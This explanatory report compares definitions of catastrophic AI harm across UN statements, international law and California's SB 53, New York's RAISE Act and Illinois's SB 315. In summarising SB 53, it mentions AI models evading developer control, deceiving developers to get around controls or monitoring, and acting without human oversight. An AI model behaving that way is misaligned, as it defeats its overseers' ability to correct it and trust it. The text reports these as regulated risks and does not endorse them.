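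None of the speakers denied that the harms the others described were real, so they differ mostly in emphasis. Bengio and Ressa combined their concerns in a joint message, quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026). They wrote that the race for advantage is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that "the sovereignty of most nations is at stake". But a legislature could not copy a definition of catastrophic harm from these speakers, because it would first have to decide whether to include the loss of democracy or sovereignty.

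The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres set up in 2023, avoided this problem in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) by sorting risks according to who or what is vulnerable. The main groups are individuals, politics and society, the economy and the environment. Loneliness and lethal autonomous weapons appear together because both can damage a person's physical or mental integrity. Sorting risks this way helps make sure that nobody's losses go unnoticed, but it is less useful for a legal threshold, which has to separate the gravest harms from the rest and identify somebody who could have prevented them.

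The Advisory Body's list shows that a classification based on misuse, accidents and war omits environmental damage, which data centres can cause even if AI works exactly as intended. Johnson reports Guterres's warning in Geneva that by 2030 data centres could use more electricity than all but five countries. The Panel also mentions their emissions and water use, but says nobody yet measures these effects in a standard way across AI's full life cycle.

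### Existential harm and cumulative harm

Humanity can recover from catastrophic harm, even when the harm is enormous. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and the world's population kept growing afterwards. Recovery from an existential catastrophe would be impossible, because humanity would be extinct or would have permanently lost its prospects. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which Bengio signed, is specifically about extinction and calls for reducing that risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

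By this definition, the loss of water and heating that Türk describes would be catastrophic but not existential, since engineers could eventually restore the services. He seems to use "existential" more loosely, to mean a threat to what people need to live. Loss of control comes closer to the strict meaning, because a system that nobody can correct might do permanent damage. A government with power over the whole world might also do permanent damage if it used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove. That could be an existential harm even if few people died.

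Sudden and cumulative harms differ in timing. An attack on a power grid happens on a particular day, and investigators can look for its cause. The harm from disinformation builds up gradually. No single deepfake destroys a society's ability to agree on facts, and each producer can truthfully say that their contribution made little difference. The Panel admits that it has only "snapshots" of these effects on people and societies, and that researchers do not understand how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in society.

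Some harms are both gradual and sudden. People might lose control of AI gradually, by handing over decisions one by one, and discover it only when they try to take one back. Disinformation could also make a sudden disaster worse, such as an epidemic in which people no longer believed official advice. A legal threshold that covers only single events would be easier to apply, but it would exclude the harms that worry Ressa and Guterres most.

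### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some researchers object to the focus on catastrophe. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that hypothetical dangers were drawing attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing. Ministers and regulators have limited time, and may spend it on a disaster that never happens while people lose jobs to biased software or find their faces in fake pornography. Companies may also prefer to discuss the distant future rather than their recent conduct.

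The objection applies especially to countries with little say in AI. The Panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It also found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. If officials in a few rich countries decide what counts as a catastrophe, they may overlook dangers that are already worse elsewhere.

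UN texts mostly treat present and future harms together. The Panel's executive summary covers abuse images, disinformation and deaths linked to chatbots before it turns to catastrophic outcomes. Türk wrote in his letter that harms from AI are already happening, according to Mesazhi. He had warned about inequality, bias and "real-world harm" at a summit in India in February (Sharma, 2026, *UN rights chief*). When he raised existential risk in a speech to the Human Rights Council, he also asked it to consider AI's effects on employment practices, democracy and the environment (Raja, 2026, *UN*).

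Bengio had also raised present harms before he joined the Panel. Ahead of the British summit of 2023, he was one of two dozen experts who urged governments to "address ongoing harms and anticipate emerging risks", according to Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage* (2023). Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* (2024) reports that he and his colleagues later listed social injustice and pervasive surveillance among the grave risks of advanced AI, though they thought losing control of autonomous systems was perhaps the biggest.

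The reply therefore works as a defence of the UN texts, but less well as a defence of the headlines, which repeated Bengio's phrase and largely left out the 1.2 million children. It may not work at all for legislation. A legal threshold for catastrophic harm would leave out most of the damage AI does now, and a government that passed such a law might think it had dealt with AI. Laws on discrimination, privacy and child safety could cover that damage, but only if legislators also made time to pass them.

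However, some measures would help with both. Independent testing could reveal whether a chatbot encourages suicide or helps with cyberattacks, and a duty to report incidents would be useful whatever their size. Countries with little say in AI also have reason to care about catastrophe. They would suffer in a pandemic too, and would probably have fewer hospitals and less vaccine. The Panel considers the global South especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage.

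The complaint about who gets a say is harder to answer, because listing everyone's harms in a report does not give anyone a say in what AI companies do. At the launch, Bengio said that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, concentrated power and sovereignty. He told reporters that no country seemed able to solve these problems alone.

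## How does international law already define grave harm?

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. A private company owned the smelter, but in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, because a state may not let anyone use its territory to send fumes that do serious injury in another state. Lawyers and diplomats have since written several definitions of grave harm, for subjects that range from river pollution to war. They did not write them for AI, but anyone drafting a legal threshold for catastrophic harm would probably start with those definitions.

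### "Significant" and "disastrous" harm across borders

The International Law Commission is a group of 34 lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. Its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) cover lawful activities in one state that risk causing "significant transboundary harm". Transboundary harm is harm to people, property or the environment in another state, or in a place another state controls, such as one of its ships at sea.

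"Significant" harm is a low threshold. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) explained that the harm must be more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real, objectively measurable effect on something like health, industry or agriculture. A chemical leak that ruined one season's harvest in a few foreign villages would probably qualify.

The second part of the definition comes closer to the UN warnings about AI. Under Article 2, the risk of significant harm includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission wanted to combine probability and severity. The definition therefore covers a factory that regularly discharges waste into a shared river, because harm is likely, and a nuclear power station, because an accident is unlikely but could be disastrous. The Commission saw these as the two ends of a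 spectrum and left out activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous.

A state worried about AI could use the second part without showing that a catastrophe was likely. But the Commission did not say how low the probability may be or how much damage counts as disastrous. It described the harm from "ultra-hazardous" activities as grave, meaning more than significant, serious or substantial. Like the governments at Bletchley, it ranked the worst harm above other kinds but did not quantify it. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, reused the formula almost unchanged in a resolution on the environment beyond national jurisdiction, also without adding a number.

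Two of the Commission's other choices suit AI well. It refused to list the hazardous activities, because new technology would soon make a list out of date and because risk depends on how people carry out an activity. It also made the test of risk objective, based on what a "properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known, so the articles still cover an operator who underestimates a danger. A dam that was safe when engineers built it can come under the articles after an earthquake, or after scientists discover a weakness in its materials. Similarly, a model that seemed harmless at release could come under them once researchers found that it could help design a pathogen. The Panel's reports would be useful evidence of what an informed observer ought to know.

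The articles are not legally binding. The Commission recommended in 2001 that the General Assembly turn them into a convention, according to the United Nations' *Law Commission Chairman Sees Prevention as Primary Aim*. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the Assembly only "took note" of them. States' duty to prevent significant environmental harm comes instead from customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

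### Does AI do harm through "physical consequences"?

The articles apply only if an activity causes harm through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this condition to exclude harm from monetary and social policy. If a central bank raises interest rates and foreign borrowers go bankrupt, their governments cannot rely on these articles. The harm must follow from the activity's physical nature, "in response to a natural law", without an intervening policy decision.

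The Commission's own example was a stockpile of weapons. The risk of an accidental explosion is covered because it comes from the explosives, but the risk that a government will use the weapons in a war is excluded because the government would first have to decide to use them.

The easiest case for AI is a data centre that pollutes the air or drains a river shared by two countries. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a preprint based on 247 projects announced between 2018 and 2025, applies the rules on transboundary harm to their carbon emissions and water use. This is ordinary physical damage, very different from what Bengio was warning about.

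Malicious use is a harder case. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a model's help, the developer's government could compare the model to the stockpile and argue that the harm came from the terrorist's decision. The victims' government could answer that the Commission meant decisions by governments, and that a state which allows dangerous materials on its territory is expected to guard against theft. I am not sure which argument would win.

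Loss of control looks more like the accidental explosion, since nobody decides to cause the harm. But the Commission also wrote that the activity must have a physical quality, and an AI agent that shuts down a foreign power grid does so by sending messages. A court might accept the physical effects of the shutdown as enough. Disinformation and financial collapse would almost certainly fall outside the articles, so a legislature that wanted to include them would have to drop the words "physical consequences".

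### What counts as a disaster?

The International Law Commission came closer to defining catastrophe in its *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016). Article 3 defines a disaster as a "calamitous event or series of events" that leads to widespread loss of life, great human suffering and distress, mass displacement, or large-scale material or environmental damage. The event must also seriously disrupt the functioning of society.

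Great suffering can meet this definition without any physical damage, and the cause does not matter. If AI agents failed and left whole populations without water and heating, as Türk fears, the event would probably qualify even if the pipes and cables were undamaged. A slow loss of trust in elections probably would not qualify, because there would be no calamitous event. The Commission wanted to exclude political and economic crises.

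The definition is less useful for deciding who should have prevented the harm. The articles mainly concern helping victims, and they give the primary role to the state where the disaster happens. If an AI agent developed in one country cut off the water in another, the second country would have to look after its people, while the developer's government would have few duties under the articles. The articles could soon have more legal force, since the General Assembly decided in December 2024 to turn them into a treaty by the end of 2027.

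### What is the difference between "or" and "and"?

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), in force since 1978, prohibits hostile environmental modification that has "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and harms another party to the treaty. Governments negotiated it in the 1970s, after the United States had seeded clouds over Vietnam to make supply routes impassable.

Unusually, the negotiators agreed on what each word meant:

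| Word | The negotiators' definition |
|---|---|
| Widespread | An area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or about a season |
| Severe | Serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets |

*Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that these definitions are in the negotiating record and not in the treaty. They still matter, since at least one government referred to them in a formal declaration on the treaty, which the UN published in its treaty series.

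In 1977, governments adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which protects the victims of wars between states. It prohibits methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. ENMOD uses nearly the same wording but with "or" instead of "and", so it requires only one of the three conditions, while the Protocol requires all three.

Three conditions that an event can either meet or fail give eight possible combinations. If "or" joins them, seven of the eight reach the threshold, and only an event that fails every condition escapes. If "and" joins them, only one combination reaches it. Suppose a legislature borrowed the three words for a law on AI and kept ENMOD's definitions:

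| Imagined event | Widespread | Long-lasting | Severe | With "or" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacked dam floods 50 square kilometres for a week and drowns 5,000 people | No | No | Yes | Met | Not met |
| A national power failure lasts three weeks in winter and kills thousands | Yes | No | Yes | Met | Not met |
| An epidemic crosses a continent and kills millions over a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met | Met |

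Most people would call all three events catastrophic, but the version with "and" would exclude the first two because they ended too soon. Even the epidemic might not qualify under the Protocol, which does not define its terms. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that works on the law of war, notes that lawyers take "long-term" damage to mean damage lasting decades. Some of them think meeting all three conditions is nearly impossible.

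When a treaty joins its conditions with "or", harm only has to meet the easiest one. ENMOD does this, and its definition of "severe" includes "significant" harm to human life, so an event that kills many people will rarely need to cover several hundred square kilometres as well. Tightening the definition of "widespread" would therefore change very little. A treaty that uses "and" requires harm to meet every condition, so one very strict definition can make the whole law useless.

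"Or" is not the right choice for every law. A low threshold suits a duty to report or investigate, but a legislature might reasonably require several conditions before imposing a long prison sentence. Some governments thought even ENMOD's threshold was too high. They tried to clarify or remove the three words during the negotiations and again at the review conferences, but UNODA records that they could not reach consensus.

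Neither treaty would cover much of the harm people fear from AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) lists a hostile purpose among the conditions for ENMOD's ban, so accidents are not covered. The attacker must also deliberately manipulate a natural process, so a cyberattack on a bank would not count. A state that used AI to plan an attack on another country's ecosystem could break ENMOD, but AI would only be its tool. *A Sleeping Giant* (2024), an article on ENMOD, argues that the treaty is an important limit on intentional environmental harm, both in war and outside it, but that limit would not cover harm caused by losing control of an AI system.

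Additional Protocol I applies when an army uses AI in a war between states. Attribution is then fairly simple, because a state is responsible for its armed forces. The damage need not have happened yet, because the Protocol also prohibits methods that "may be expected" to cause it (Sands and Galizzi, 2012). The United States has not ratified the Protocol. The ICRC's *Fighting without planet B* (2021) treats the ban as customary law that binds every state, but several governments disagree.

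### "Catastrophic" in the nuclear ban treaty

The word "catastrophic" appears in a binding treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. In its preamble, governments express concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons, and say that these consequences cross borders and have grave implications for human survival.

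The preamble to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warns of "catastrophic humanitarian consequences", but no duty in the treaty depends on harm being catastrophic. Article 1 prohibits the parties from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A party that kept one small warhead would break the treaty, and nobody would have to prove that the warhead could cause a catastrophe. The preamble explains why the ban exists, and a court could use it to interpret an unclear article, but it does not set a legal threshold.

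This is how a red line works, and it needs no forecast. Drawing one for AI would be much harder. An inspector can recognise a warhead, but the model that helps one scientist with a vaccine may help somebody else with a pathogen. A ban on AI would have to name something people can identify, such as a system that controls the launch of nuclear weapons. The right countries would also have to join. No nuclear-armed state, including the United States and China, has joined the nuclear ban treaty.

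### Due diligence and the 2025 climate opinion

The duty to prevent significant transboundary harm is one of due diligence. A state must make a serious effort to prevent the harm, but the International Law Commission wrote that it "does not guarantee that the harm would not occur". Türk's demand for "cast iron guarantees" therefore goes beyond what international law normally requires.

Governments have long disputed what counts as a serious effort. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. When the United States claimed compensation, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The arbitrators did not accept this, and said that Britain had overlooked its obligation to amend its laws if they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse its failure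 to supervise an AI company by saying it had never passed a law on AI.

In a more recent example, a 1986 fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel, owned by the private company Sandoz, polluted the Rhine as far as the Netherlands. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence by not adequately regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

The International Court of Justice set out the modern duty in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. States must have suitable laws, enforce them, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. The more likely and serious the harm, the more a state must do. It must also seek the scientific information it needs, although the Court expects less of poor countries than of rich ones.

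The Court also treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that ignores plausible signs of a risk may break its duty before anyone has proved that the risk is real. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation if there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

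Principle 15 also uses "or", in the phrase "serious or irreversible damage", so permanence matters separately from size. This could be useful for AI, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall every copy. The decision is irreversible, even though any damage that followed might not be. Principle 15 covers only damage, and only to the environment, so a law on AI would have to say whether irreversible decisions count too.

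The climate opinion is most useful for harm that has many causes. The Court held that the duty to prevent harm applies to cumulative damage, even if it is hard to identify each state's share, and rejected some governments' argument that it covers only direct damage from one state to another. Harm from disinformation and dependence on AI also accumulates in a similar way.

But the opinion is about the environment, and the Court relied on unusually strong science. It called the standard of due diligence for climate change "stringent" because the risk is "indisputably established", citing reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN's AI panel has said it cannot yet estimate the size of some of the gravest risks. A government could therefore accept the whole climate opinion and still say it owes much less care over AI.

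### Who would be responsible for harm done by AI?

Suppose an American company's AI agent disables hospitals in Kenya. Because the company is private, its conduct does not normally count as that of the United States. The International Court of Justice dealt with the same problem in the climate case, where private companies produce many of the emissions. It held that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them. Kenya would therefore have to show only that the US government had a duty to supervise the company and neglected that duty, not that the government controlled the agent.

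Lawyers disagree about whether such a duty exists outside environmental law. An article on the legal site Just Security says states "arguably" must exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents in their territory. In the older debate over cyberattacks, Coco and de Souza Dias, in *Cyber Due Diligence*, describe a patchwork of protective duties that could help hold a state accountable for an attack from its territory when nobody can prove who carried it out. Others reply that governments at the UN have accepted due diligence in cyberspace only as a voluntary norm, and that too few states treat it as law. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) sets out this disagreement and examines what a growing number of governments have said about it.

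Supporters of a binding duty can cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That principle is not limited to the environment. The word "knowingly" could still protect a government that did not know what an AI company was doing, at least until somebody warned it.

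Compensation requires more proof than responsibility does. A state can break its duty without causing any damage, but a victim seeking compensation must show what the Court calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. Kenya would have to trace the failure of its hospitals to the agent, and then to something the US government should have done but did not. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, sees the complex internal processes of machine-learning models as a source of new legal difficulties. In the climate case, the Court noted that scientists can calculate each state's share of emissions, but there is no similar inventory for AI.

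The difficulty grows when several companies are involved. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is the obvious defendant, but the American company's responsibility is unsettled. It is also unclear which country would be the "state of origin" under the Commission's articles. The articles give priority to the state where the activity takes place, which might be where the company trained the model, where the servers are or where the user typed the instruction.

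States owe their climate duties to the whole international community, so any state may demand that another stop a breach, even if it has suffered no damage itself. No court has said the same about AI. A risk of human extinction would seem to concern every state, but a government that wanted to object before any harm occurred would first have to persuade a court that it does.

Due diligence also leaves a gap that better evidence would not close. A government that regulated a company carefully would not have broken its duty if a catastrophe happened anyway, and it would owe nothing under these rules. Tran therefore looks to areas such as nuclear energy, where operators can be liable without fault and governments may pay for losses beyond what private insurers cover. Tran describes potentially catastrophic AI harms as those whose consequences would exceed any single state's capacity to regulate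 or remedy. This definition is based on the capacity to respond rather than the number of deaths or the area affected. It also means that no national compensation fund would be large enough, and Tran doubts that rival governments will readily agree to create an international one.

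## How do American state laws define catastrophic risk from AI?

Three American states have defined catastrophic risk from AI in numbers, which neither the UN nor any treaty has done. California came first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws apply directly to the companies that train frontier models, so nobody has to show that a government failed to supervise them.

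### What does SB 53 mean by catastrophic risk?

The enacted text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), requires either that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or that property losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
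- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so an attack that put 51 people in hospital and killed nobody could be large enough. Two official summaries missed this and described the threshold as more than 50 deaths: the September analysis *SB 53* by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and *SB 53* by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). Casualties and property damage are also counted separately, so an incident that killed 40 people, injured nobody else and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

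Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of equity does not count. A stock market crash set off by AI agents could therefore cause hundreds of billions of dollars in paper losses without reaching the threshold.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) joins the casualty and property figures with "or", as in ENMOD, but joins everything else with "and", so the list of conduct matters at least as much as the numbers. A model that cut off a city's water through a plain malfunction might kill hundreds of people without doing any of the three things on the list.

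The list is especially narrow on cyberattacks. A draft from July 2025 covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" one. The final version covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it would probably exclude one in which criminals directed a model step by step to shut down a power grid. This gap is surprising because the UN Panel's evidence on malicious use is strongest for hacking.

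The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but SB 53 defines neither word and sets no minimum probability. Lawyers generally call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. A developer need not think a catastrophe is likely for the risk to qualify, but a far-fetched scenario would not be enough.

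Finally, the developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release, must "materially contribute" to the harm. This is easier to satisfy than a requirement that it "cause" the harm. Terrorists who release a pathogen are the main cause of the deaths, but the developer of a model that gave them expert help may still have contributed. A government might argue under the International Law Commission's articles that the terrorists' own decision breaks the causal link, but that argument would be much weaker in California.

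SB 53 also excludes three kinds of risk, including risk from the federal government's lawful activity and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for federal activity would seem to leave out most military use, as the UN General Assembly did when it set up the Panel.

The remaining exclusion covers information that is already publicly accessible in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A company can therefore cite a textbook in its defense, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers scattered facts into a usable method. The Assembly committee thought this ability made frontier models more dangerous than search engines, so the exclusion presumably does not apply if each fact is public but the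 method is not. A developer could still dispute what counts as "substantially similar".

### Who has to comply, and what must they do?

A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

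All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, with details such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. They must also report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They may not retaliate against safety staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk.

A large frontier developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk and how it secures the model's weights. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company.

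SB 53 does not stop developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Its definition of the term mainly determines what they have to assess and write about. But a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, so if it has promised not to release a model above a certain capability level, breaking that promise violates state law. Companies' voluntary thresholds become binding in this limited way. A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

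The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller one would face for failing to report an incident.

### Why does SB 53 need a second, lower threshold?

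A catastrophic risk is a forecast. California also wanted to hear about things that had already gone wrong, so SB 53 has a separate category, the "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
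- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Some of these require only one injury, and deception requires none. However, deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, which excludes many of the laboratory results that worry researchers.

A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

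A single threshold would have worked badly for both incident reports and developers' frameworks. If developers had to report only catastrophes, the first report might arrive after more than 50 people were dead or in hospital. The Assembly committee wanted incident reports to help people identify and address potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". But if the frameworks had to cover every way a model might injure one person, the plans for a pandemic could be hard to find among plans for bad medical advice.

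The legislature then weakened this early warning. In the version the same committee analysed in July 2025, any unauthorised access to a model's weights was a critical safety incident. The September amendments limited several categories of incident, including this one, to cases of actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result.

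The definitions for whistleblowers are a little wider. They cover any foundation model a frontier developer makes, not just its frontier models, and they count property damage as well as injury when someone steals the weights. A safety employee may therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a smaller model that the company does not have to mention.

### Where did the figures come from?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in *SB 1047*, analysed an early version of the vetoed bill, which was based on "hazardous capabilities". These included enabling someone to cause "mass casualties" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though the bill set no number of casualties. They also included $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from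 a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. The last category was "other comparably severe threats".

That wording was flexible, because a court could have applied "comparably severe" to a disaster nobody had foreseen. It also focused on AI's contribution, because the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without the model. But no developer could have known in advance how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

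SB 1047 also attached much heavier consequences to its definition. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause a critical harm. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down, and penalties could have reached 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power.

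The version of California's SB 1047 that the Assembly passed, by 41 votes to 9, required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, Fortune (2024) reported. Damage from several related incidents could count together toward the bill's $500 million threshold, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These objections had little to do with the bill's figures for harm. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

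Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that lawmakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger a foundation model adds to what people could already do with older technology. The Assembly committee gave this as the basis for SB 53's list of conduct, arguing that each item would once have required expert knowledge.

In July 2025, SB 53 had thresholds of more than 100 people harmed and $1 billion in damage, the latter twice SB 1047's figure. The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, the legislature had lowered the first threshold to 50 people and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct".

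The committee's September analysis says that the amendments narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and lists many of the changes. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower casualty figure, however, widens the definition, and the committee did not explain either that figure or the $1 billion. Perhaps lawmakers accepted a lower casualty figure because they had narrowed so much else, but that is a guess.

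### How do New York and Illinois compare?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Descriptions of the Act from 2025 are therefore often out of date. The original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has lower fines and no provisions on outside audits or whistleblowers.

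New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, giving developers 72 hours compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and both the office and the state's Attorney General will be able to enforce parts of it against large frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the delay until January 2027 gives developers more time to prepare.

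Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| Bill or law | People harmed | Financial harm | How the harm must arise | Status |
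|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (March 2024 version) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crime or "comparably severe" threats | Governor vetoed a later version in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (July 2025 draft) | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct; list includes assisting a cyberattack | Legislature amended it |
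| SB 53 (enacted) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident; weapons, autonomous cyberattack or crime, or evading control | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (final) | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

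The states differ more in how they check developers' claims. Illinois is the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement takes effect in 2028. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Unlike New York, Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

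Because the definitions are nearly identical, developers do not have to run a separate assessment for each state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois have roughly 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported, which would make the shared definition something like a national standard. Congress could still override it, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said that Illinois was "not willing to wait for Congress to act".

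### What do critics say, and how have the drafters replied?

The figures could be criticized as arbitrary. AI is no different at 51 victims than at 50, and the record contains no explanation of why lawmakers preferred 50 to 100. A defender could reply that any exact number will look arbitrary, as a speed limit does, and that developers need a clear rule. Business groups made a similar point about the bill's whistleblower protections. They complained that one of the tests, "specific and substantial danger", was too subjective, and asked for a "brightline threshold".

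An arbitrary threshold is easier to defend if someone reviews it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The department will therefore review the computing threshold regularly, while the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless legislators change them.

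Another criticism is that the definition leaves out slow harm. The Assembly committee warned that AI propaganda could undermine democratic institutions, and noted that bias, privacy violations and lost jobs had already had real effects. None of these comes from a single incident of the listed kinds. Deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" may also have excluded some ordinary crime. If a model stole $20 million from each of 60 banks over a year, the thefts would total $1.2 billion and would surely have been one scheme under the old wording, but a developer could now argue that they were 60 incidents.

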